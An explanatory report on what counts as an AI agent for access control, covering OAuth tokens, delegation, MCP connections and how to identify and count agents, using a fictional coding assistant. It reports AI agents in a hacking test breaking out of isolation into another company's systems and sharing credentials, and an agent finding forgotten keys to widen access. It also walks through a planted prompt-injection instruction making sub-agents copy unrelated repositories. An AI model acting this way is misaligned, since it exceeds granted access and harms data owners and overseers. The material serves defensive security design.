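# What counts as an AI agent, and why the answer matters for security and authorisation

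## The question and the access-control terms it depends on

AI agents are software systems in which a language model (a program trained to produce text in response to text) chooses actions and other software carries them out. People use them to write code, search company records, book travel and send email. Much of this work involves requests to services that hold private information. These services use access control, which means they have rules on who may read, change or run what, and they usually record who did so.

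Applying those rules requires a name for whoever makes the request. When a person signs in to a website, the name is the person's. A request from an AI agent could plausibly go under several names. Suppose a running program sends a request to a service that stores source code. The program acted on output from a model, which a different company may operate. That output came from one particular stretch of work, which a person probably started with an instruction. The service's operator has to decide which of these to check, whose permissions apply, and which name to log. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards, reduces the problem to whether this agent may take this action for this party now. Nobody can answer that until someone has decided what "this agent" refers to.

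Agents also make it harder to determine what a user has permitted. Clicking a button or submitting a form is a clear grant of permission that an auditor can find later. South points out that a user may instead forward an agent a long email thread with a one-line instruction, and the agent then has to infer the extent of its authority from material that doesn't state it.

### How a language model becomes able to act

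On its own a language model only returns text. It becomes able to act when a program passes that text on to other software. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe the arrangement as a loop. For a request to repair a failing test in some code, it runs like this:

1. A person gives the program an instruction. This step is optional, since a scheduled job or another agent can also start the work.
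2. The program sends the model its context: the instruction, any standing instructions from the developer, descriptions of the available tools, and results so far. A tool is a function that the program can call, such as "read a file" or "run the tests".
3. The model's output names a tool and the input for it, say the file that contains the failing test.
4. The program calls the tool.
5. The tool returns its result, here the contents of the file. The program adds the result to the context and goes back to step 2.

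The loop ends when the model's output indicates that the task is complete or when the program's own logic stops it, for instance after a fixed number of rounds. The program can then report back to the person. Writers disagree on whether "agent" means the model, the program or the whole arrangement. Kasselman and colleagues use it to mean the program.

A tool can be another agent, so one call in step 4 can start a second loop, called a sub-agent, to do part of the task. The loop's context also matters for security because it mixes the user's instruction with whatever the tools return, including files, web pages and messages from strangers. A model may follow a sentence in that material as if the user had written it. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants such a sentence.

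The description comes from an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Drafts are not standards, but this one has support beyond its six authors, who work for companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. An IETF working group adopted Kasselman and colleagues' text, and by September 2026 a draft under the group's own name had replaced it.

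### Principals and credentials

Security engineers use the word principal for anything that an access-control system can identify and grant permissions to. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and "thus the unit of accountability". This assumes that whoever holds the permissions also answers for their use. With an AI agent, the two can be different, because the permissions may belong to a person while a model chose the action.

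A principal doesn't have to be a person. Microsoft's documentation page *Security Principal* gives a backup program as an example, and in Windows a group of users can also be a principal. So the concept doesn't rule out an AI agent, but it is difficult to say which thing would be the principal.

Every principal is subject to authentication, which confirms that it is who or what it claims to be, and authorisation, which determines what it may do once authenticated. Authorisation can fail even when authentication succeeds, as when a service correctly recognises an employee and then lets her open a file she should not have access to.

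A principal authenticates by presenting a credential, such as a password or proof that it holds a secret cryptographic key. In the loop above, the program should hold the credentials and the model should never see them. Kasselman and colleagues make this an absolute requirement because a prompt injection could otherwise get the model to disclose the credentials. Even if the credentials stay secret, a planted instruction can still lead the model to output a tool call, which the program then makes with its own valid credential.

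### Access tokens

Before 2012 or so, a person who wanted one program to fetch her data from another service often had to give the program her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The program has to store the password, and it gets access to everything the user can reach, with no time limit. She can cut off one program only by changing the password, which cuts off all the others too. A break-in at any one program exposes everything the password protects.

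OAuth, the standard that Hardt edited, gives the program its own credential. His example is a printing service that needs a user's photos from a photo-sharing site. The printing service, which OAuth calls the client, asks for access. The user signs in and approves the request at an authorisation server that the photo site trusts, so the printing service never sees her password. The authorisation server then gives the printing service an access token, a digital pass that it shows to the photo site with each request. The token has a limited lifetime and a limited scope, meaning the kinds of access it allows. "Client" here always means the program, not the customer.

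Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, sets out a common format for these passes. Simplified, and with readable names in place of the usual strings of characters, a token for a coding assistant might look like this:

```
{
  "sub":       "alice",
  "client_id": "coding-assistant",
  "aud":       "code-host",
  "scope":     "read write",
  "exp":       "7 October 2026, 17:00"
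}
```

The `sub` field, short for subject, holds the user whose authority the token carries. The `client_id` field identifies the program that asked for the token. The `aud` field, short for audience, holds the service where the token is valid, and `exp` holds the time it expires. A real token also carries the issuer's name, the time of issue, a serial number and a signature.

When the code host receives this token, it verifies the signature, looks for its own identifier in `aud`, and checks that the time in `exp` has not passed. If any check fails, it refuses the request. If all pass, it still has to decide whether to authorise the particular action, which Bertocci says it should do by combining the scope with any other information it has. In this example, the scope "read write" does not list any repositories, so the code host would need its own record of which ones the approval covers.

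Both `sub` and `client_id` are required, even when no person is involved. A program that runs every night on its own behalf gets a token whose `sub` identifies the program. The same field can therefore identify a person in one token and a program in another. Bertocci warns that if programs could choose their own identifiers when registering, a malicious one could choose the identifier of a highly privileged user, and a service that checked only `sub` would treat the program as that user.

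### Delegation and impersonation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for swapping one token for another, gives the usual definitions of two ways a program can act for someone else. Under impersonation, A receives B's rights within set limits, which can be as tight as a short lifetime, a narrow scope or a single use, and a service that sees the token cannot tell A from B. Under delegation, A keeps a separate identity, and everyone understands that A is acting for B with some of B's rights. "In a sense, A is an agent for B", they write, using "agent" in its legal sense.

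The token records delegation in an extra field, `act`, which names the actor. A token with Alice in `sub` and the assistant in `act` means that the assistant is acting on Alice's authority. To get a delegation token, a program has to submit two tokens, one for the user and one for the actor; with the user's token alone, it can only get an impersonation token. A token can also nest actors to record a chain in which one service called another. Of these actors, Jones and colleagues allow only the current one to count in access decisions, and treat the earlier ones as history.

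The sample token above has no `act` field but identifies the assistant in `client_id`. Writers disagree about whether that is enough. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent in `client_id` and the user in `sub`. South also wants a token with two distinct identities, but lists `act` among the places for the agent. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual's draft, separates three things: `client_id` identifies a program's registration, `sub` the party who authorises, and the entry inside `act` the party who uses the authority. Each writer's choice of field depends on what they take an agent to be. If the agent is the registered program, `client_id` already identifies it, but if the agent is one running copy among hundreds, they all share the same `client_id` and something else has to tell them apart.

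### Alice, Bob and the coding assistant

In this fictional example, Alice is a programmer and Bob is her colleague. Their company keeps its code in repositories, which store files and their history of changes. Alice uses a coding assistant from a model provider, the company that runs the model and the product around it. She reaches the assistant through her provider account, which holds her settings, history and connections to other services. The assistant has OAuth approval for some of the repositories that Alice can open.

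| | May read | May write to |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 40 repositories | 12 of the 40 |
| The coding assistant | 10 of Alice's 40 | 4 of those 10, all among Alice's 12 |
| Bob | 3 of the assistant's 10 | none |

Alice asks the assistant to fix a bug in repository A, which is one of the 4. Her instruction opens a session, which is one continuous stretch of work by the model, from first instruction to end, with one shared context. The session starts two sub-agents to divide the work. One of them reads a bug report in which an attacker has planted an instruction to copy files from two other repositories, B and C. Repository B is one of Alice's 40 but not one of the assistant's 10, while repository C is one of the 10. Fixing the bug does not require access to either. How much of the copying succeeds depends on whose permissions the code host applies.

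Bob matters because colleagues share tools, so he might give the same assistant a task or read what it writes after it has used permissions wider than his.

### Four answers and three questions

There are four candidates for the thing that a security rule should mean by "the agent" in Alice's case.

- The agent is the user's account, so that whatever the assistant does counts as something Alice did.
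- The agent is the running program, which engineers call a workload, with its own identifier and credentials and its own approval for 10 repositories.
- The agent is the single session, so that today's work on repository A and tomorrow's work on something else belong to two different agents, even if the same program does both.
- The agent is an account holder in its own right, with a lasting entry in the company's directory and an owner, much as a member of staff has an entry and a manager.

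All four answers appear in current practice or in proposals. South reports that services today often log an agent's request exactly as they would log the user's own, which amounts to the account answer whether or not anyone chose it. Kasselman and colleagues set out their loop under the heading "Agents are workloads". McGuinness's *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (2026), another individual draft, adds an identifier for each instance, or running copy, of a platform, because one `client_id` can cover many instances running at the same time. An instance is not quite a session, since one copy may handle several sessions, but the draft addresses the same problem, that the program's name covers too much. For the directory entry, South cites products from Microsoft and Okta and a proposed extension to the standard companies use to create and remove staff accounts.

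The differences show up in three questions an investigator would ask the morning after the planted instruction: which name is in the log, what the holder of that name is allowed to do, and what stops when someone switches it off. A post on McGuinness's blog, *Client instances are actors not new clients*, describes a company facing these questions. Its records show that a certain agent program acted for a certain user, but not which running copy acted or whether that copy had started a compromised sub-agent. The company therefore cannot tell whether to revoke one copy or disable the program altogether. For Alice's employer, each option has a different drawback. Suspending Alice's account also stops her own work. Disabling the assistant stops it for every colleague who uses it. Ending the session stops any copying still under way but leaves the bug report in place for the next session to read.

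## Which systems are called agents, and which part of a system is the agent

Writers agree that Alice's coding assistant is an AI agent. They agree much less about simpler software, such as a chatbot that searches a staff handbook or a script that calls a model once a night. A company with a rule for "all AI agents" has to know whether the rule covers these systems. Once it has settled that, it still has to tell one agent from another. Alice's assistant consists of a model, an account, a running program, a session and more, and someone has to choose which of these gets the name and the permissions.

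### Definitions and what their authors wanted from them

The term "agent" is older than language models. Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook since 1995, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. For a program, reading a file can be perception and writing to a screen can be action, so the definition covers nearly all software. Russell and Norvig accepted this because they wanted a tool for analysing systems, not a way to separate agents from everything else.

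In *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) distinguished agents from other programs. They required an autonomous agent to sense its environment and act on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, so that its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program fails this test, they argued, because its output doesn't normally change what it reads next, and because it runs once and then waits for someone to start it again. They accepted that a thermostat passes, since the heating it switches on changes the temperature it measures.

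Many programmers now use a shorter definition. In September 2025, Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, settled on saying that an LLM (large language model) agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He had collected many competing definitions and wanted one that people could use without having to explain it. The loop is the one described in the previous section.

Security writers have tended to define agents by the actions they take. South counts an AI system as an agent if it acts towards specific goals, based on decisions made while the model is running. This excludes simple chatbots that only produce text. He also gives a second definition, "identified and authorized software that uses language models to interact with external resources", which is hard to use in a security rule. Suppose Alice installs an assistant without telling her employer and gives it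 her password. Nobody has identified or authorised that software, so it isn't an agent by the second definition, although it is the kind of software the employer would most want its rules to cover.

The US government's definition comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes widely used security guidance, and its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds worked examples of that guidance. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked for public comment on a planned NCCoE project. It defines agents as systems that can make decisions autonomously and act on them, with limited human supervision, to achieve complex goals. The project will cover architectures in which a system takes in instructions, uses them to gather further context from other resources,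 processes the results, "potentially" takes some action, and returns a response.

Models that answer only from their training are out of scope, and so is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's context before the model answers. The second exclusion seems inconsistent with the description, because a retrieval system does everything on the list if action is optional. Booth and colleagues give no reason for it, though they may have thought that a system that only looks things up needs no new rules.

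The project also limits its scope to agents inside an organisation, where the organisation can control both the agent and the systems it reaches. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Alice's assistant is in scope because her employer controls both the assistant and the code host it uses. A stranger's assistant that sent the same requests to the same code host would be out of scope, even if it were the same software.

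The NCCoE's current project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI agents", short for super intelligence, where the paper had "AI agents", but otherwise keeps the definition nearly word for word. According to *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, the change comes from a September 2026 executive order that required federal agencies to use the term. "Superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human, but the NCCoE's page uses "SI" for ordinary office software that runs on a language model.

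Microsoft needed a definition because it sells a special kind of account for agents, which it calls an agent identity. It describes an agent as an application that tries to achieve a goal by understanding its environment, making decisions and acting on them autonomously with the tools available. Microsoft lists a model among the key components. But it also uses the phrase "model based agents", which suggests there are other kinds, and says the part of the program that runs the loop can be as simple as a set of decision rules.

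The password-manager company 1Password, one of the companies that answered NIST, uses a different test. Its post *NIST and AI agents* (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026) treats agents as machine workloads that can reason, and holds that this ability separates them from other workloads. The test matches most people's intuition about what is new. It is hard to apply as a rule for access control, though, because a service receiving a request can check a credential but cannot check whether reasoning produced the request.

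### The same six systems under each definition

Six systems show how far these definitions part. All of them could exist at Alice's company.

- A plain chatbot answers from the model's training and has no tools.
- A retrieval chatbot searches the company's documents for every question, because its program always does so, and answers from what it finds.
- A nightly script sends each new bug report to a model once, gets back one of four labels and files the report under that label.
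- Alice's coding assistant reads files, changes them and runs tests.
- A browser assistant works in the user's own signed-in web browser, where it reads pages, clicks and types.
- A rule-based bot contains no model. It posts a reminder on any bug report that has gone 20 days without a reply and closes the report if 10 more days pass.

| | Russell and Norvig | Franklin and Graesser | Willison | South | Booth and colleagues | Microsoft |
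|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | Yes | Unclear | No | No | No | No |
| Retrieval chatbot | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Nightly script | Yes | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Coding assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Browser assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Set aside | Yes | Yes |
| Rule-based bot | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |

South explicitly excludes the plain chatbot, and Booth and colleagues explicitly exclude both the plain chatbot and the retrieval chatbot. South acknowledges that broader definitions include agents that operate a computer directly, but leaves those agents outside his paper's scope. The other entries come from applying each definition's wording to the system, and "unclear" means the wording supports either answer. For example, South's first definition suggests that the retrieval chatbot is not an agent, because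 the model's output doesn't choose an action, but his second suggests that it is, because the software uses a model and an external resource.

The rule-based bot is an agent under some definitions but not under others that look similar. Franklin and Graesser would count it for the same reason as the thermostat, since its reminders affect whether anyone replies, and it checks for replies. Willison's definition excludes it because it has no model. Booth and colleagues use "software and AI agents" in their title and ask the public how the two differ, so they haven't decided.

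### What a yes or a no does to the security rules

Leaving out the plain chatbot costs little. It never sends a request to another service, so the code host has nothing to authorise.

The retrieval chatbot is different, even though it too only produces text. Suppose it can search all of the company's repositories, and Bob asks a question whose answer is in repository B, which he can't open. If the program searches with its own broad permissions, the answer may reveal the contents to him. Booth and colleagues ask how to determine whether a user may see a response that an agent has assembled from several sources, and that question applies fully to the systems they exclude. Their exclusion only limits the scope of a project, but a company that copied it into its own policy would leave this problem uncovered.

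The nightly script's risk depends on what the program does with the model's output. Someone who plants an instruction in a bug report can at worst get the report filed under the wrong label, because the program accepts only four answers. Applying agent rules, such as approval steps, would add work for almost no protection. If a programmer changed the script to run whatever command the model returns, a planted instruction could delete a repository. Willison's definition would still exclude the script, because it makes one model call and has no loop.

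Excluding a kind of system from the definition of "agent" matters most for browser assistants. When Alice's coding assistant contacts the code host, it presents an access token that identifies the program and carries an approval for 10 repositories. A browser assistant in Alice's signed-in browser presents no such token. The code host receives the same requests as if Alice had clicked, so the limit is her 40 repositories, and an attacker's planted instruction could reach repository B as well as repository C. South warns in his summary that agents like this bypass the controls on programs' requests. His recommendations for present-day agents mostly concern OAuth and similar arrangements, which would explain why he left browser agents out. As a result, "agent" in those recommendations doesn't cover browser agents, which the recommendations protect least.

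Excluding the rule-based bot seems right. No model reads the bug reports, so a planted sentence has no effect, and ordinary rules for program accounts can deal with a bot that has too many permissions. Microsoft's reason for a separate kind of account also supports excluding the bot, which is a stable program with a known owner. Microsoft argues that accounts for ordinary applications assume such a program, while agents may appear and disappear thousands of times a day.

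In these six cases, the risk depends less on whether a system is called an agent than on whether strangers' text can reach the model, what the program lets the model's output do, and whose permissions the program uses. A company could base its rules on those facts without settling what "agent" means. It would still need a definition to make an inventory or to decide which products must have an agent account. South's first definition works reasonably well for those purposes if the company adds the browser assistants back.

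### How many agents Alice's company has

If everyone adopted that definition and agreed on every row of the table, Alice's employer would know that its rules cover the coding assistant, but it would still not know how many agents it has.

One afternoon, Alice has two sessions open, one to fix the bug in repository A and one to update some documentation. The bug session has started its two sub-agents. Bob, who has his own provider account, has one session open. The provider is running two copies of the assistant program. The first is handling Bob's session and Alice's bug session, including its sub-agents. The second is handling Alice's documentation session.

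In *AI Identity*, a survey by the Singapore organisation AIFT of standards and products, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) divide non-human identity into four types and argue that conflating them leads to mismatched solutions.

- **Model** identity belongs to the trained artefact: the weights, which are the learned numbers that determine the output, together with the model's structure and the record of its training. Two products that run the same weights have the same model identity, however differently they behave.
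- **Agent** identity, in their narrower use of the word, belongs to a configured deployment. It includes the standing instructions, any persona, the tools the deployment may call, and its credentials.
- **Workload** identity belongs to a particular running process or container. One configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once.
- **Delegated** identity consists in what a person or organisation has authorised something to do on their behalf. An OAuth access token can carry it.

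The seven layers of Alice's assistant fit this scheme as follows.

| Layer | What it is in this case | Number that afternoon | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model behind the assistant, the same for every customer | 1 | Model |
| Provider | The company that runs the model and the product | 1 | None |
| Provider account | Alice's and Bob's accounts | 2 | None |
| Configuration | The employer's standing instructions and list of tools | 1 | Agent |
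| Running instance | The two copies of the program | 2 | Workload |
| Session | Alice's two and Bob's one | 3 | Agent |
| Sub-agent | The two that the bug session started | 2 | Agent or workload |

So the company has one agent, or two, or three, or five if sub-agents count alongside the sessions. Two of the counting methods give two agents, but they group the sessions differently. Counting by account groups Alice's two sessions and leaves Bob's separate, while counting by running copy groups Alice's bug session with Bob's session and leaves her documentation session separate. An administrator who responds to the planted instruction by shutting down the copy that ran it would interrupt Bob's work and leave Alice's documentation session running.

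The definition can be sound without giving us a way to tell one agent from another. In the same way, a law can define "motor vehicle" well, but the police still need number plates to tell cars apart. Everybody agrees on which object a number plate identifies, but there is no such agreement on which part of an AI system an agent's identifier should refer to.

The difficulty hardly arises with people, and Otsuka and colleagues explain why. A person has one body, recognisable from day to day, and birth certificates, employment records and fingerprints all refer to it. Someone can have several accounts, but the rights and duties belong to one individual. An AI agent has no such fixed identity. Its weights can run in many places at once, it may keep no memory between sessions, anyone with the right access can rewrite its instructions, and it has no legal standing of its own. The Kantara Initiative,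 an industry body for digital identity, met the same problem when it tried to extend its catalogue of identity risks to agents. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the group wrote a separate framework because agents can exist for seconds or indefinitely and anyone can copy them at scale.

The same article mentions a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The research organisation METR investigated and counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation and about 700 that joined the attack. These figures make sense only if each separately running copy or session is an agent. Counting by model would give only one attacker or a handful. The agents also shared working Hugging Face credentials with each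 other, and a service that identifies users by credential treats all agents using the same one as a single user.

### Whether confusing the types leads to mismatched solutions

Otsuka and colleagues make this claim when they introduce the four types, and they back it up by explaining what each type's credential does not prove. Alice's case supports what they say on at least two points.

Suppose her employer responds to the planted instruction by requiring the assistant to prove its workload identity with a certificate showing that the genuine program is running on an approved machine. This protects against an impostor program, but the planted instruction didn't replace the program. The genuine assistant read a bug report and then asked for the files in repository C, with a valid certificate and within its approval for 10 repositories. Workload identity "authenticates the container and not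 the content", as Otsuka and colleagues write, so the certificate doesn't show whether a planted instruction has entered the session's context.

Approving a system by its model causes a similar problem. If the security team tests the assistant and then adds its model to a list of permitted models, another department can use the same model in a program with write access to the payroll system, and the list permits that too. The model card, a document that usually accompanies a model, describes its training data, intended uses and test results, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that it gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model running is the one described.

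The claim is weaker when each workload handles only one session. A provider could start a new copy of the program for every session, let it serve one user with one configuration, and destroy it at the end. The workload's certificate would then also identify the session, and treating the workload and the session as the same thing would do no harm. Whether the two are separate depends on how the provider runs its software, which the customer often can't see. So the claim holds as a warning about shared deployments but isn't true of every deployment.

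Their own scheme also merges the configuration and the session, which this report needs to keep separate. The agent type covers the configuration, which may stay the same for months, but their summary gives its lifecycle as a session or a task. Alice's employer has one configuration and three sessions, and "agent identity" could mean either. The scheme leaves out the provider account too. That is understandable in a list of non-human identities, since the account is Alice's, but it omits what many organisations use. In figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent principals, 45.6% run them on shared API keys (secret strings that a program presents in place of a password), and the rest let them inherit a person's credentials.

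The paper that defines the delegated type acknowledges that it differs in kind from the others, because a model, a configured agent or a workload can each carry authority from somebody else. Knowing that the assistant acts for Alice therefore doesn't tell us which layer is acting, but it does add the constraint that authority should never grow as it is passed along. The assistant has approval for 10 repositories, so a sub-agent can receive access to at most those 10, and for this bug it needs only repository A.

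Experts disagree about how far the mismatches reach. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that agents need identity infrastructure designed from first principles, and that extending the infrastructure built for humans cannot work. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that draws on public comments, Fisher and Galluzzo see sharing passwords with agents and giving them permanent keys as old mistakes, and consider existing standards a sufficient starting point. The survey by Otsuka and colleagues partly supports this view. In it, they rate the workload standards as ready for use, and OAuth as adequate when a user delegates to one program directly. The serious gaps they find are in longer chains of delegation and in governance.

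### Whether an agent's identity should outlast its task

Booth and colleagues asked the public what metadata is essential to an agent's identity, and whether that metadata should be fixed or "ephemeral (e.g. task dependent)". They also asked whether to tie an agent's identity to specific hardware, software or organisational boundaries. In Alice's case, an identity tied to hardware would identify the running copy, one tied to software would identify the program or its configuration, and one tied to organisational boundaries would identify an account or an entry in the employer's directory.

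A fixed identity gives the employer one name to search for in its logs and one name to revoke. It also hides changes, because the provider may replace the model after the security team has approved the name, which then refers to a system the team has never tested. John Fiske, who chairs Kantara's group on identity risk, uses "identity drift" for a related problem, in which an agent's capabilities change but its permissions do not. He also warns that identities can remain, with working credentials, after the agent is gone.

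An identity that lasts for one task avoids most of this. The session that fixes the bug in repository A would have rights only to repository A and lose them at the end, so the planted instruction couldn't have reached repository C. But if every task gets a new name, the log fills with thousands of names that are each used for one task. An investigator who wants to know whether the assistant has followed planted instructions before would have to link those names through something that lasts, such as the configuration or Alice's account. A log entry could probably hold both a lasting name and a temporary one.

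Microsoft's product shows how the two can be mixed without anyone pointing it out. The company justifies its agent accounts by citing agents that exist for minutes. But in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents with little programming, an agent gets its account when somebody creates it, and that person is recorded as its sponsor. The identity belongs to what that person built, and every later conversation with it apparently uses the same identity.

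NIST's questions drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk in November 2026. The NCCoE has published a summary of the responses and now takes further comments on a rolling basis. In their August post, Fisher and Galluzzo give part of an answer. They write that agents should have their own unique identifiers, bound to the user or system that operates them, and that short-lived agents should have short-lived credentials. This leaves open how long the identifier should last.

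In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) followed with ten principles. As Biometric Update summarises them, each agent should have minimal, temporary and revocable access under an accountable identity separate from those of its users and of other systems, and an investigator should be able to trace the agent back to whoever launched it. "Launched" fits a session or a running copy, which somebody starts, better than it fits a configuration that a whole department shares. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. In its planned demonstrations, it will have to issue credentials to some particular layer.

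## The agent as the user's account

One way to deal with the counting problem is to say that Alice's company has no agents to count. On this view, Alice uses a coding assistant as she uses a browser or a text editor, and whatever the assistant does through her account is something she did with it. If that is right, access control doesn't need a new kind of principal, because Alice is already a principal.

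### Why a person's account might be enough

Most software on a personal computer runs under the user's account. When Alice opens a text editor, the operating system lets it open the files that she can open. A script that she writes to rename a thousand files also runs as her, though she doesn't choose each new name. If a mistake in the script wipes a folder, nobody suggests that the script should have had its own account. The log records the deletion under Alice's name, and the company asks her about it.

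A defender of the account answer can say the same about the assistant. Alice picked it, gave it the task and can close it. A language model makes the steps in between harder to predict, but she accepted that when she chose to use one. Even Otsuka and colleagues, who want new identity infrastructure for agents, say that an agent's identity comes from delegation by a person or an organisation. If a person or a company is ultimately responsible, it's fair to ask what a separate identity for the agent would add.

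This approach is also practical because Alice's employer already has a list of accounts, rules on which repositories each one can open, and a procedure for closing an account when somebody leaves. It can keep using these without deciding whether the agent is the configuration, the running copy or the session.

South partly supports this view. He treats an agent that calls outside services as essentially a client application like any other, and he thinks current OAuth rules work well when the agent stays within one organisation's systems and its user waits while it works. He thinks they also work well when a consumer uses an AI tool to reach her own services. These cases cover much of what people do with assistants. He expects trouble when agents work unattended, cross between organisations, or act for several people with different permissions at once.

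### Borrowed logins and connected accounts

An assistant can act on Alice's account in two ways, and they have quite different results for security.

With a borrowed login, the assistant uses Alice's own sign-in. She might give it her password, let it work in a browser where she has already signed in, or run it on her laptop under her user account. As with the browser assistant described earlier, the code host can't distinguish its requests from hers.

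With a connected account, Alice signs in to the code host once and approves linking it to her provider account. From then on, the assistant presents an access token that carries her authority and identifies the program. The assistant's approval for 10 repositories works this way.

Whether a user gets a connected account or a borrowed login can depend on a technical detail that she never sees. Many products now make these links through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for a program that runs a model to reach tools and data elsewhere. The service offers its tools through an MCP server. Under MCP's authorisation specification, a server that the program reaches over the web should follow the specification's OAuth-based rules. A server that runs on the user's own machine and exchanges text directly with the program should instead take its credentials from its environment, meaning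 the settings on that machine. On Alice's laptop those are likely to be Alice's own credentials, so the same protocol can produce a connected account in one case and something close to a borrowed login in the other. The specification also makes authorisation optional, so an MCP server can comply with it without doing any authorisation checks.

### How a connection works, step by step

Suppose that the code host runs an MCP server on the web and Alice wants to link it to her provider account. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that such a link involves more parties than a user and an application. There is the user, the host (the application she uses), and one or more clients, which are the parts of the host that each keep up a connection to one server. The link follows the usual OAuth pattern:

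1. **Request.** Alice chooses the code host in her provider account's settings. The provider's program sends her browser to the authorisation server that the code host trusts, along with its own `client_id` and the scopes it wants. The authorisation server needs some record of the program first, and registration between organisations has problems of its own.
2. **Sign-in.** Alice signs in at the authorisation server with her normal company login. South recommends that MCP servers leave this job to a dedicated authorisation server, because the company's IT staff can then manage the assistant's permissions in the same place as everyone else's.
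3. **Consent.** The authorisation server shows her which program is asking and for what. She approves access to the 10 repositories.
4. **Token issue.** The authorisation server sends a one-time code back through her browser, and the provider's program exchanges the code for an access token. MCP uses a protection here called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The program invents a secret before step 1 and sends only a scrambled version of it with the request. It has to produce the original when it exchanges the code, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
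5. **Storage.** The provider keeps the token with Alice's provider account. It often keeps a refresh token as well, a longer-lasting credential that lets the program fetch new access tokens without asking her again. South notes that a long task may outlast its first access token, so some form of renewal is hard to avoid.
6. **Use.** The program sends the token with every call to the code host's tools. If the MCP server is only a front for some other service, it also has to authenticate there. In October 2025, South found that MCP had not fully standardised this last part and that developers often built their own arrangements.

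The Model Context Protocol blog announced that the protocol's 28 July 2026 version tightened authorisation and made the core stateless, so a server doesn't have to remember earlier requests.

None of the six steps ties Alice's approval to a session. The sample token in the first section identifies Alice in `sub` and the assistant in `client_id`, but no field identifies the task for which she gave approval. Unless the provider adds its own limit, the approval Alice gave while thinking about today's bug also covers tomorrow's session on the documentation, and a session she opens next year if the refresh token still works.

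Alcorn (2026), in *Delegated personal agents*, reports much the same from practice. He operates a personal agent that acts on one person's accounts, often unattended. The connections available to it grant broad, long-lasting permissions that don't change with the task, such as full permission to send when the task only requires reading. He sees no standard way to grant access for one task and a limited time. This is one operator's experience with services he doesn't name, and he says he hasn't checked whether existing OAuth extensions already cover his cases. NIST mentions one that might, Rich Authorization Requests, which lets a program request much more specific permissions. The gap may therefore lie more in what services have adopted than in what the standards allow.

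A stored approval can also do harm when its owner isn't using it. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security* describes a breach at Vercel, a company that hosts websites. A Vercel employee had given an outside AI tool wider OAuth access than it needed. Credential-stealing malware later infected the tool's vendor, and the employee's token gave attackers access to Vercel's internal systems and its customers' environments.

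### What the account answer means for Alice

Borrowed logins and connected accounts give Alice's employer different answers on the morning after the planted instruction.

| | Borrowed login | Connected account |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the log | Alice | Alice, plus the assistant if the code host records `client_id` |
| Limit on the assistant | Alice's 40 repositories to read, 12 to write to | 10 repositories to read, 4 to write to |
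| What the planted instruction can copy | Files from B and C | Files from C |
| How to stop it | Suspend Alice's account or end her sign-in, which stops her own work | Withdraw the approval, which stops all her sessions with the assistant but not Alice |

The connected account does better on every row, but it is less clear that it still counts as the account answer. Alice can open repository B and the assistant can't, so the code host is treating the program as something with permissions of its own. A defender could reply that Alice is still lending the assistant her access but limiting it to 10 repositories, since the assistant never gets anything she lacks. That reply is reasonable as far as the permissions go, but it gives up the idea that the assistant's requests are simply hers. The objections mostly concern the borrowed login, which is the pure form of the answer.

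### Objections to borrowed logins

In their August post for NIST, Fisher and Galluzzo call credential sharing a bad idea in all contexts. When two parties hold the same password, a service can't find out which of them is making a request. Fisher and Galluzzo are most concerned about non-repudiation, which means that a person can't later credibly deny having done something. Financial transactions and the sharing of health records depend on it.

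Suppose the log records that Alice deleted a repository. Before she had an assistant, that entry was good evidence that she did it. If the assistant uses her login, the entry would look the same whether Alice deleted the repository herself, she told the assistant to delete it, or the assistant followed an instruction that a stranger planted in a bug report. Alice may truthfully deny responsibility, but a dishonest employee could make the same denial. A rule that people answer for everything done under their accounts would settle whom to blame, but the security team would still not know whether to look for an attacker.

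Fisher and Galluzzo make a similar complaint about assistants that run on a laptop under the user's account. Such an assistant can do everything the user can, including things she doesn't fully understand or hasn't agreed to. The company also has trouble keeping a central record of its agents, and people tend to leave permanent keys in files on their machines. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent pursuing a goal may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access. If Alice's laptop also holds an old key to something else, her agent may be able to reach more than her 40 repositories.

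Alice's assistant differs most from a text editor or a script in where its actions can come from. A script does what its author wrote, so the author's name is a good guide to the source of its actions. The assistant also takes in text from people Alice has never met, and may act on it.

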